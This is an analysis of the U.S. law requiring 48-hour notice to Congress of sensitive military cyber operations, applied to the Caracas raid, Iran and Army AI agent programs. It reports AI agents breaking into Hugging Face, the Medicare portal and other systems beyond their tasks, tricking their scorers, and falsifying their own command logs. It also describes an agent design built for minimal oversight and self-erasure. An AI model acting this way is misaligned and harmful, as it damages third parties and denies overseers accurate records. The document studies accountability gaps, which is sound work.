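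If the unnamed sources were right about the blackout and had no permission to talk, they disclosed a sensitive military cyber operation, and the Secretary also owed the committees the immediate notice required after a leak. Outsiders cannot check whether he had that duty or met it. Trump's own remark was not a leak, since a President may disclose what he likes.

### Hostilities before, during and after the raid

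The exemption for open war requires both hostilities with the target and public acknowledgment of them.

Before the raid, the United States was not in hostilities with Venezuela and had not publicly acknowledged any. The military had been destroying boats that it said carried drugs since September 2025, and in October the administration reportedly told Congress that it was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. That term describes a conflict with an armed group, so it did not cover Venezuela as a country. On November 3, by which time the boat strikes had killed 64 people, a senior official said they did not amount to hostilities, according to Roll Call (2025). So any cyber effect against the Venezuelan government in the weeks before the raid required notice to Congress if its risk rating was high enough.

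American and Venezuelan forces fought during the raid, which counts as hostilities on almost any definition. But Caine said the cyber effects began as the aircraft approached, which may have been before anyone had fired. The timing makes little difference, because the raid depended on surprise and the government had not acknowledged any hostilities beforehand.

After the raid, the President publicly described the strikes, but a clear acknowledgment of hostilities with Venezuela is hard to find. Rubio called the raid a law enforcement matter. On January 28, he said in his *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (Rubio, 2026) that there "is no war against Venezuela". Roll Call's *Rubio leaves door open to more military action in Venezuela* (2026) reports that, when senators pressed him that day, he said the War Powers Resolution applies to "sustained" military actions. By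 that standard, it would not apply to a raid with about two hours on the ground.

Other evidence suggests that the raid did involve hostilities. In a letter of January 14, which the office of the Senate Republican Leader (2026) quoted, Rubio promised to report any "new military operations" that introduced American forces into hostilities. The word "new" suggests that the raid had been such an operation. The Reiss Center's database also classifies the President's report as concerning actual or imminent hostilities, but marks this as described in the report or inferred from it.

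The Justice Department's legal opinion does not settle the matter either. Its Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, wrote the opinion on December 23, eleven days before the raid. According to *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a critical analysis on the national security law site Just Security, the office accepted that the operation would be a use of force and would create an international armed conflict, but thought the President could likely conclude that it fell short of "war in the constitutional sense". That phrase concerns a different question, whether the President needs Congress to authorize the fighting. An operation can fall short of constitutional war and still count as hostilities.

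A Pentagon lawyer who wanted to avoid the notice would have to show both that announcing strikes amounts to acknowledging hostilities, which is plausible, and that an acknowledgment made after the cyber operation counts, which is a weaker argument for the same reason as in the radar example above. If Cyber Command caused an effect that night, the Secretary most likely owed the four committees a written notice.

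### A narrow reading of "hostilities"

Section 395 takes the word "hostilities" from section 4 of the War Powers Resolution, so fifty years of argument about that law also applies to section 395. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* traces the argument. The House committee that drafted the resolution chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". In its report, the committee included confrontations in which nobody had yet fired, if there was a "clear and present danger of armed conflict".

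The executive branch soon settled on a much narrower definition of hostilities. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the working definition was a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing in Libya no longer amounted to hostilities, because the mission, the danger to Americans, the risk of escalation and the means were all limited. The Office of Legal Counsel and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee disagreed. The Trump administration made a similar argument about the boats in 2025, saying that mostly unmanned aircraft were doing the shooting, from too far away for the boats' crews to harm any Americans. Yet the President had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September, and Just Security argues that he could have done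 so only because it counted as hostilities.

Presidents have reason to prefer the narrow reading because the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit does not apply if there are no hostilities. Once a president reports hostilities, the fighting must stop after 60 days unless Congress has approved it.

The White House's narrow reading of "hostilities" works against the Pentagon under section 395, because the exemption from notice depends partly on hostilities. Suppose that in November 2025 Cyber Command had wiped the servers of a cartel that the State Department lists as a foreign terrorist organization and whose boats the military was openly sinking. On the House committee's reading, the United States was in hostilities with the cartel and had in substance said so publicly, so no notice would be due. On the White House's reading there were no hostilities, and the Secretary would have to notify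 the committees within 48 hours if the risk was rated medium or high. The narrow reading spares the President a deadline that could end a campaign but requires a classified letter about each sensitive cyber operation within it, a trade few Presidents would hesitate to make.

The effect is even stronger for a campaign conducted only through networks. Its operators do not exchange fire with anyone, so under the 1975 definition the campaign never counts as hostilities and never qualifies for the exemption.

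The text of section 395 weighs against the Pentagon using the narrow reading for the clock and the broad one for the notices. Congress wrote "as that term is used in section 4 of the War Powers Resolution", which ties the two laws to one meaning. But the Pentagon applies section 395 in private, so outsiders would not see an inconsistent reading unless a member of the committees objected.

### The war with Iran

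The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. At a Pentagon briefing two days later, Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", and that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks". Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) and The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* both reported the remarks. Caine claimed a cyber effect more plainly than anyone did about Caracas, though Breaking Defense (2026) noted that he did not describe what Cyber Command had done. An analysis in Lawfare treats the two episodes as a shift towards acknowledging cyber operations in public.

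That openness does not by itself affect whether a notice is required, because the exemption depends on the government acknowledging hostilities, which it can do without mentioning Cyber Command. The government did acknowledge hostilities with Iran. On May 1 the President wrote to Congress that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated", dating the end to a ceasefire on April 7. Just Security remarked that administrations usually avoid using the word so directly. During those weeks of open war, a cyber operation against Iran needed no 48-hour notice, however high the risk, and Congress could first learn of it at the quarterly briefing. But if the "first movers" disrupted Iranian sensors before the government had announced anything, that operation still required a notice under the better reading of the rule.

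Since April 7 the position has reversed. If hostilities have ended, the exemption has ended too, and a sensitive cyber operation against Iran again requires notice to Congress. Critics say that hostilities never stopped. The United States kept up a naval blockade, an American destroyer disabled an Iranian ship on April 19, and on May 4 American forces shot down drones and cruise missiles and sank six speedboats. Even if the critics are right, the Pentagon must still give notice, because the government denies that hostilities are continuing, and operations in hostilities it has not acknowledged require notice too.

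The weak point is who acknowledges on behalf of the United States. On the day of the letter, Trump told a political rally in Florida, "We're in a war." A formal letter to Congress ought to outweigh a remark at a rally, but section 395 does not rank them, and a lawyer seeking the exemption could quote the President. Congress also took a position in June, when both chambers voted to direct the removal of American forces from hostilities with Iran, the first time they had done so since 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The administration treated the vote as not binding, according to Mediafax's *Senatul SUA blochează încercarea de a opri războiul lui Trump cu Iranul*, and in November the Senate rejected a further resolution by 51 votes to 48. It would be odd if a vote to end the fighting supplied the acknowledgment that excuses the Pentagon from reporting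 on it. The more natural reading is that the executive branch has to make the admission, since it would benefit.

### What the Caracas raid had that made notice possible

Whether or not Hegseth sent Congress a notice in January, someone could have written one, because the start of the operation was planned. Montgomery estimates that the military needed months to find the cyber targets and days to work out the physical ones, and then combined them in a plan that "took a night". Lawyers had given their opinion before Christmas, and commanders waited for suitable conditions before sending in the force. If Cyber Command prepared a concept of operations, as section 395 presumes, the risk ratings were already written down.

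The end was nearly as clear. The troops left, and the operators supporting them knew when they had caused their last effect. The operators may have left software in Venezuelan systems, but that would be continued access, which does not delay the notice. A staff officer with the plan and the operators' log could have drafted the letter on Saturday afternoon and asked the operators about anything unclear.

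## The Army's AI agents: what is one operation, and when does it end?

The staff officer who could have written up the Caracas raid had a plan, a log and operators to question. If an AI agent had caused the effects, he would have depended on whatever record the agent sent back. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, is developing agents in two efforts. People check the agents' work every day in Task Force Lexington, while in ECHOTRIBBLE the command wants an agent that reports back as little as possible and then erases itself.

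### Task Force Lexington

The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026, and its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed it in August. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, eight to ten civilians and service members build agents for jobs that people do in cyber units, such as examining individual computers for signs of an intruder (host analysts) and looking for ways into a target's network (exploitation analysts). Eubank said the team had agents copying human work routines within about 45 days. By August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the Defense Department's network every day.

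Much like a recruit, an Army AI agent must qualify for a job before it goes on a supervised mission, and staff retrain it after a mistake, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. Eubank told a panel that because every agent trains for a work role, "there's no rogue things going on here", as AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported. Training can't guarantee that, since qualified soldiers also exceed their orders. But a supervisor who knows an agent's job can notice when it does something else. By October the task force had mapped out an entire team of agents for defending networks. Eubank said then that none "have strayed to this point", according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, but outsiders cannot check this.

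At an Army conference on October 12, Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said each team of agents checks in daily with a human team, which reviews its work and retrains it if necessary. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves an action before it takes effect, which is a stronger safeguard than a daily review. Eubank may have meant that people do both, but a daily review alone would let an agent act before anyone had checked the action.

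A daily review would be enough to meet section 395's 48-hour deadline. Suppose an agent disables a foreign army's server one minute after the morning review. A person finds out the next morning, and the Secretary still has about 24 hours to notify Congress. With a weekly review, the deadline could pass nearly five days before anyone knew about the operation.

Eubank said the command was asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Ceder, who covered the conference for Military Times, reported that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. The board will face considerable pressure to say yes. Eubank told the audience that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months.

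Most of the work officials have described is on the Department's own network, so it rarely raises a question under section 395. But Eubank also listed attacking networks among the command's uses for agents, and the 48-hour rule would become relevant if agents took a wider role in those attacks.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described ECHOTRIBBLE on October 19, drawing on documents that the command had circulated to possible contractors. Public records confirm that the program exists and most of its dates. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, and the command's technology center run the competition together. The nonprofit works for the command under an "Other Transaction Authority" agreement, according to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center's *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*. Such agreements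 are exempt from many of the usual government contracting rules.

The organizers presented the program to 43 people from 29 organizations on June 24. On July 16 they asked for white papers through SAM.gov, the government's contracting site, as Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reported. Companies sent in 65 papers, and five of the companies presented their ideas between October 6 and 8. The assessors picked one bid on the last day. Stanciuc's *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026) reported on October 20 that the nonprofit had not named the company and said a statement of work and a contract would follow.

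In slides for the June event, the organizers scheduled a prototype for about November 23, some six months after work began. But they chose a bid in October, and six months from then is April 2027, so the November date has slipped unless the company works much faster than planned. Help Net Security noted that in October nobody outside the program knew whether a working tool existed.

According to the public papers, the tool would find and neutralize targets while moving through networks on its own, and it "must operate with minimal human oversight". The other details come from the leaked documents, which Stanciuc had not seen. According to these, the program is mainly for offensive missions, and neutralizing a target can mean disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Any of those would be a cyber effect. The agents should report back as little as possible, hide any transmission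 they must make, and destroy themselves when they finish, ideally before the victim notices. Operators would set "predefined triggers" to tell an agent what to attack, according to *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* in Tom's Hardware.

These are requests to a contractor, and the Army may accept less than it asked for or add human approvals before anyone uses the tool. The command did not answer Biddle's questions.

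Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above the Army's own cyber command, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. A command official told him that everyone there was "doing their own 'home brew' thing" with AI. If that is right, different offices may also count their agents' operations differently.

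### One agent, ninety days

Section 395 gives the Secretary 48 hours "following such operation" to notify Congress, but does not specify how much one operation includes. With an agent, one operation could plausibly be the whole plan that a commander approved, one deployment of the agent from its release to its end, or each of the agent's actions that causes an effect.

Suppose Cyber Command approves a plan to disrupt the supply network of an army whose country is at peace with the United States. Planners rate the risk of political retaliation medium, so section 395 applies. On day 0 a soldier releases one agent. Six hours later it disables a server, and it disables two more on days 2 and 9. It finds nothing else to attack and erases itself on day 30. Its only report reaches the command on day 33, and until then nobody on the American side notices the outages. The commander closes the plan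 on day 90.

| What counts as one operation | When it ends | Notice due | The report arrives on day 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved plan | Day 90 | Day 92 | 59 days before the deadline |
| One deployment of the agent | Day 30 | Day 32 | 1 day after the deadline |
| Each action that causes an effect | Hour 6, day 2, day 9 | Hour 54, day 4, day 11 | About 31, 29 and 22 days after the deadlines |

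Only the plan reading gives the command time to find out what happened before the Secretary has to notify the committees in writing. It also allows that notice to come 83 days after the last outage.

### The whole plan

The statute supports this reading well, because the retaliation rating comes from the "concept of operations". Congress apparently expected officials to rate what planners had described, which would normally be a whole plan.

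Military usage supports this reading too. The Defense Department's dictionary of military terms defines an operation as a sequence of tactical actions with a common purpose or theme. Three outages in one supply network, all for the same reason, easily fit that definition. The committees could also learn more about what the military was trying to do from a letter about the whole plan than from a letter about one disabled server.

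But a plan ends when a commander closes it. If the commander in the example extends the plan for another 90 days, the notice is due on day 182, five months after the agent is gone. If he keeps extending it, the notice never falls due. This could happen even if he isn't trying to avoid Congress, because some missions, such as disrupting a hostile army's hackers, have no natural end.

The timing also makes little sense given the quarterly briefings. By day 92 a calendar quarter must have ended since the release, so the committees might already have heard about the first outage in a briefing. Congress already had the briefings when it created the 48-hour notice, and it is very unlikely to have wanted an urgent notice to arrive after a routine briefing.

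### One deployment

When an agent works alone, the last thing a person does is release it. Section 395 covers "an action" that the armed forces carry out, and it is natural to treat the release and everything that follows as one action. A commander would also have approved it as a whole, so Congress would receive one notice for each decision to release an agent.

Doctrine partly supports this reading. Some editions of the Department's dictionary also define "operation" more broadly, as carrying out a military mission. The 2018 joint manual on cyberspace operations distinguishes missions, such as offensive cyberspace operations, from the smaller actions that units take to accomplish them, such as cyberspace attacks. One task given to an agent looks more like a mission than like a plan or a single attack.

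The command may not know when an agent's operation has ended. Everyone involved could see when the troops left Caracas, but in the example the command receives nothing on day 30. On day 32, when the deadline passes, the staff cannot tell whether the agent is still working, has finished, or has been captured by the foreign army's security team. The report arrives on day 33. If it never came, the staff might never learn the date from which to count the 48 hours.

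Treating the deployment as ending with its last effect, on day 9, would make things worse, because the notice would then be due on day 11, and nobody can know that an effect was the last until the agent has stopped.

One of the June slides shows the ECHOTRIBBLE software making copies of itself for other devices on the same network. If all the copies belong to one deployment, that deployment ends only when the last copy is gone, so a copy on a switched-off laptop could keep the operation open for years.

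A defensive agent may be designed to run indefinitely. In another project, Griffin, the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October for a pilot worth a total of $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, described its purpose to the October conference as "an autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator". He has acknowledged that fuller autonomy raises policy and legal questions, AFCEA reported.

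Such an agent might guard a network for years. Few of its responses would require a notice, because blocking an intruder on an Army server normally affects only the Army's own machines. But since 2019, a defensive operation inside the Department's networks can require one if officers intend it to disrupt a foreign army's computers and rate the risk high enough. If the agent's whole deployment counted as one operation, the notice for such a response would not be due until 48 hours after the Army switched the agent off.

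### Each effect

The definition in section 395 requires "an action" that is "intended to achieve a cyber effect". Congress changed "cyber effects" to the singular when it rewrote the test in 2021. There is only a weak argument that this change makes each effect a separate operation. A general rule at the front of the U.S. Code treats singular words as including the plural unless the context shows otherwise, and in military usage a single tactical action is only part of an operation.

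The strongest argument for starting the 48-hour clock at each outage is the purpose of the law. The sponsors in 2017 wanted members of Congress to hear about events that might cause a crisis while it still mattered. A foreign government retaliates because its servers failed, whether or not the American plan has ended, so notifying Congress after each outage serves that purpose best.

The obvious drawback is a flood of notices. Eubank's comparison of two days with six months implies that an agent works about 90 times as fast as a person. He was talking about analysis, and nobody has shown the ratio holds for attacks. If it did, a team that used to cause one sensitive effect a month would cause three a day. Chesney thought even the old volume of low-risk notices might have been wasting the committees' time.

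The notices would be easier to manage if they were combined, though. Section 395 does not bar the Secretary from putting several operations in one letter, so a letter every two days, or at most 183 a year, could cover any number of effects. Committee staff could read that many, provided that someone in the Pentagon knew what to report.

The risk ratings are a more serious problem. An operation needs a notice only if someone "determined" that it was risky, and planners make that decision before they release the agent. The agent then chooses which servers to attack. If every outage is a separate operation, a Pentagon lawyer could say that nobody rated the outage on day 9, so no notice is due. Each effect should take the rating of the plan behind it, because whoever approved the agent also accepted the risks of what it was meant to do. The next section covers unintended effects, which are harder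 to deal with.

Of the three, the deployment reading seems to fit the statute's words best, because it follows the decision a commander actually made. The plan reading fits them nearly as well but defeats the purpose of the 48-hour deadline. The Pentagon still has an obvious reason to prefer the plan reading, because it is the only one an officer can always comply with when an agent isn't reporting back.

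### What a daily report would change

Now suppose that the agent in the example reports once a day, as the agents of Task Force Lexington do. The outage at hour 6 appears in the report at hour 24, which leaves 30 hours before the earliest deadline in the table. The command learns of the day 2 outage by day 3 and of the day 9 outage by day 10, each with at least a day to spare. When the agent erases itself on day 30, the report due on day 31 does not arrive, and the staff have a day to work out why.

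The agent in this version chooses its targets just as freely, so a 48-hour notice depends much more on how often an agent reports than on how much it decides for itself.

Frequent reports may not be possible. A defender might spot any transmission, which is presumably why the contractor documents call for as few as possible. The public papers also call for the tool to work in "air-gapped" networks, which have no outside connection, so an agent there may have no way to report at all. The command can sometimes learn what happened by other means, such as when a server it has been watching goes offline, but that may also be impossible in an air-gapped network.

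The stealth that makes timely notice difficult may also remove one of the reasons for sending it. An agent that rarely transmits and then removes itself should get a lower rating for detection, one of the five risk findings in section 395, than a team of operators who connect every day. The other four findings would still apply, and an attack on a foreign army will usually carry some risk of retaliation, but that risk also looks smaller to planners who are confident that nobody will trace the attack.

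### Self-spreading programs came first

One objection is that cyber operations using programs that act alone are not new. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, spread by itself and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. No operator chose its steps after its release, and it infected many machines unrelated to the plant. Congress wrote the 48-hour rule seven years after Stuxnet's discovery and made no exception for programs that act alone. Tom's Hardware compares the planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents to computer worms.

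The objection is right about the end of an operation. If Cyber Command had released a worm in 2018, it would have had the same difficulty saying when the deployment was over. A military lawyer with a good answer for worms can use much of it for agents.

An officer with Stuxnet's code could have written a notice describing the target, the intended effect and the latest possible end without any report from the program, though he could not have known whether it had worked. Its developers decided in advance what it would do, and researchers who took it apart could see which equipment it targeted and the date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading. An officer with a copy of an AI agent knows its goal and permissions, but he needs a report much more than Stuxnet's developers did, because which three servers the agent chose depended on what it found.

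The difference is smaller if the "predefined triggers" are narrow. An agent allowed to attack only one kind of server in one named network is similar to a worm, and planners could roughly predict what it would do. They could not if the trigger were broader, such as any machine that supports the foreign army's logistics. It is unclear from reporting on the leaked documents how narrow the triggers would be.

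A worm like Stuxnet took specialists a long time to build, so a government could release only a few of them. If agents make such operations quick and easy, a gap in the law that once concerned a few unusual cases could affect routine work.

### Who carried it out

Section 395 applies only if the operation "is carried out by the armed forces". The fact that an agent is not a member of the armed forces would be a weak argument for avoiding a notice. If the Navy lays a mine and a ship hits it three weeks later, the Navy sank the ship, although no sailor chose that ship or that moment. An agent chooses more than a mine does, but its acts still can't be attributed to anyone other than the force using it. Eubank has also said that his command treats each agent "just like a human operator", which makes it hard for the command to disown what an agent does on its orders.

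A subtler version of the argument accepts that the armed forces acted but says that their only action was releasing the agent. In the example, the operation would then end on day 0 and the notice would be due on day 2. The command could always meet this deadline, because it knows when it released the agent. But in ordinary speech an operation includes the action it was meant to carry out, and nobody would say that an air raid was over when the bombers took off. The notice would also contain little, because even if the Secretary waited until the deadline at hour 48, 42 hours after the first outage, he would know only the plan and the time of the release.

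If the program goes ahead, a private company will build ECHOTRIBBLE. The military would still be carrying out the operation, just as the Air Force carries out a strike when its pilot fires a missile that a company made. That is less certain if the company's engineers also run the agent, by watching it, restarting it or changing its instructions.

The policy that Rudd described to senators reserves destructive operations for military personnel, but the Department can change that policy, and section 395 does not repeat it. If a contractor's engineer released the agent on a colonel's instructions, the operation would fall outside Chesney's paraphrase of the section, "carried out entirely by the armed forces". The history of the text might also support excluding it, since Congress dropped the 2017 bill's reference to foreign partners and so seems to have cared who carried out the operations.

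The better view is that the operation counts. The engineer works for the colonel, unlike a foreign partner, which has its own government and chain of command. If hiring him were enough to remove the duty, the Pentagon could avoid the whole section by using contractors. But the text does not say this plainly, and a lawyer could argue the opposite in private.

The company might also know things that the Army does not. If an agent ran on a company's computers, the company would have a record of each step, and its staff could learn about an outage before any officer did. Eubank says his command has deliberately avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of cost, although industry still supports the work. An agent inside a sealed network could not use a company's computers anyway, and nobody outside the network would have a record of its steps.

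### Who can settle the reading

The Secretary's written procedures could adopt any of the three readings, and may already have done so without the public knowing. Nothing in the text clearly forbids the plan reading. The requirement that the procedures protect "operational integrity" is a poor reason to hold back a notice until a silent agent has finished, even if it might seem to support the delay, because a classified letter to four committees does not alert the target unless somebody leaks it.

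A change to the procedures requires 14 days' warning to the committees, but Army Cyber Command's governance board can affect the notices as much without changing the procedures. The board's job includes compliance and "the effective deployment of capabilities", according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*. Each time it lets an agent work unsupervised, it influences whether a person will learn of an effect within 48 hours. Section 395 does not require anyone to tell Congress about that decision, unless the Secretary's procedures already fix how often an agent must report.

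## When agents leave their assigned scope: intent, risk ratings and late discovery

In 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests and research tasks. Section 395 does not apply, because civilians ran the agents and the armed forces had no part in the incidents. The incidents are still relevant to the section because the companies published dates that show how long an operator can take to learn what its agents have done. Army Cyber Command says that none of its agents has strayed, so it has no comparable dates to publish.

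### What the agents did and when their operators found out

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. But according to OpenAI's August technical report, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and July 13. They ran commands on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

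Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a channel OpenAI had not meant to exist, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete because of a flaw in the test. These agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task.

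OpenAI had several warnings. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message channel and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the security test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on the signs.

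Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had breached its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' stored files only on July 20, after a new alert. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly on July 21.

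An earlier break-in took much longer to surface. On June 18 (early morning on June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal refused it some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

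OpenAI discovered this on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing an address for public tip-offs, and staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

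Anthropic searched its records because of what had happened at OpenAI. On July 30 it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. It had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The earliest of these break-ins dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organizations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. The review had skipped a set of test sessions, and when Anthropic went through those in August it found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on September 9 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

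The table compares each delay with 48 hours. Where Anthropic gave only a month, the range covers the first through the last day of that month. The Medicare dates are Australian.

| Incident | Act | Operator found out | Victim told | Made public | Act to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 7 days (5 over) | Same day (within 48 hours) |
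| Medicare portal | June 19 | August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 54 days (52 over) | 29 days (27 over) |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 85–114 days (83–112 over) | 3 days (1 over) |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | 182–242 days (180–240 over) | Unknown |

These operators would have missed a 48-hour notice deadline every time if it had run from the act. If it had run from discovery, only OpenAI's message to Hugging Face would clearly have been on time. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend. OpenAI took four weeks to send an email about something it had already written down, so late discovery explains only part of the Medicare delay.

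The companies found the Medicare and Anthropic incidents through reviews they began after the Hugging Face attack, and might otherwise still not know about them.

### Whose intent counts

Most of what these agents did would not have required a notice even if the military had done it. They mainly copied information, and on the plain reading of section 395, gaining access is not a cyber effect. At the Medicare portal, the agent created one small test file on the server and read it back, which hardly changed anything. The questions are harder when an agent breaks something.

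Suppose Cyber Command releases an agent to disable a server that a foreign army uses to schedule its trucks. The country is at peace with the United States, and planners rate every risk low. The agent can't get into the server, so it breaks into the private company that runs the army's login service and shuts that service down, which makes the truck server fall back on a simple password. Hospitals in the country use the same login service, and their staff can't sign in for a day. The agent then disables the truck server and stops on day 3. An analyst first reads its log on day 12.

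Section 395 requires an intended effect but does not specify whose intention counts. It could be the intention of the people who approved and released the agent, or the agent's own.

There is a case for counting the agent's own intent. Its log might show it stating a goal, comparing several ways of reaching it, and choosing to shut down the login service because that would open the truck server. If a soldier had written the same log, readers would conclude that he intended the shutdown.

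Anthropic's incidents show that a legal test based on the agent's aims would work badly. In one, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. Because the model had not identified the company when it published the package, the test would not cover the original break-in.

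The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One concluded that it had reached a real company and carried on. Another reasoned correctly that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A third stopped when it worked out that the target was real. If the agent's intent counted, the duty to notify Congress could depend on whether the agent had recognized that its target was real, and a lawyer would have to establish that from its log within two days. The log may not be reliable. METR found that agents had replaced the recorded version of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These cases were small trials of the technique, but METR couldn't rule out having missed others.

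Ordinary usage also supports reading "intent" as the intent of the people rather than the agents. OpenAI called its models' actions at Hugging Face "unintended", although hundreds of agents had worked on the attack for days. After the Medicare break-in, a spokesperson said the models "took actions we did not intend". Both statements refer to the company's intent.

The commander in the example did not intend to lock hospital staff out of their computers. But the intent test in section 395 requires only that an action be intended to achieve an effect against a country, and he released the agent to disable an army's server. If everything the agent did until day 3 is one operation, that operation passes the test whatever else the agent hit. If each effect is a separate operation, the login outage has to pass the test by itself. Nobody at the command intended the outage, and its immediate victim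 was a private company.

The breadth of the order also matters. Suppose the commander had authorized the agent to disable "any system that supports the army's transport". The login service arguably fits that description, so he intended to disable it, just as someone who tells a taxi driver to take any route intends whichever one the driver picks. If he had named only the truck server, shutting down the login service would clearly have been outside his intention. So on the reading that treats each effect separately, a commander who sets careful limits owes Congress less notice when the agent ignores them than a commander who sets hardly any.

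The closest military equivalent of the companies' incidents is a test that goes wrong. Suppose a unit tests an agent on a closed practice network in Maryland, and the agent escapes and shuts down a foreign ministry's email. Nobody intended effects outside the practice network, so the operation does not meet the intent test. If the trial counts as a training exercise, the exception for exercises also applies, because it depends on where the effects were meant to occur, which here is only the United States.

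### Risk ratings for a target nobody chose

Planners rated the truck operation low on every count because they considered only the trucks. Once the agent has attacked the login service, there are three ways to treat those ratings. They might still stand, since nobody has changed them. They might no longer apply, since they describe a different target, but then nobody has "determined" anything about the login service. No notice is due in either case. The third possibility is that someone reads the log and makes a new finding.

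The text allows re-rating more readily for some risks than for others. The retaliation rating has to come from the concept of operations. If the command amends that plan to continue the mission, it could include a new assessment. Once the operation is over, there is no plan left to amend, so the old rating probably stands.

This is a serious limit, because political trouble may be the main result when an agent strays. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare break-in "relatively minor", but it led to a government taskforce, a forensic investigation, a personal complaint from the Prime Minister to OpenAI's chief executive and talk of legal consequences. An officer rating such an event afterwards would put the collateral effects at low and the political risk at medium or higher. Of these two findings, section 395 ties only the political risk to a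 document written in advance. Whether an ally's anger counts as "retaliation" is a separate question, but legal consequences come closer to it than a complaint does.

Collateral effects are easier to rate late, if the finding that an operation will "result in" them can refer to what actually happened. That was the better reading, though not a certain one, in the case of the human team that accidentally cut off an ambulance dispatcher. This reading matters more when an agent chooses its own targets, because a forecast for the planned target may be unrelated to the harm. It would let an officer who learns on day 12 that hospitals lost access for a day determine that the operation resulted in medium or high collateral effects. The other findings are less certain. If the agent's detour exposed a source that the NSA was using, an officer could fairly find afterwards that the operation had a high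 intelligence loss. A "probability of detection" is hard to assess once the victim has announced the break-in, because detection has already happened.

However, no provision requires anyone to make a new finding, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the first person to look may see little reason to make one. The staff on call on June 27 knew that agents were using an internal service in ways the company had not planned, but judged that the test could continue. Stopping it would have interrupted useful work, and they had only partial information and no sign yet of harm outside the company. A duty officer at a cyber command would often be in the same position, with a commander waiting for results.

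Planners could avoid much of this if their original ratings included the risk that an agent will leave its target, which is an obvious source of collateral harm. If they rated the truck operation medium for this reason, it would require a notice even when the agent stayed on its target.

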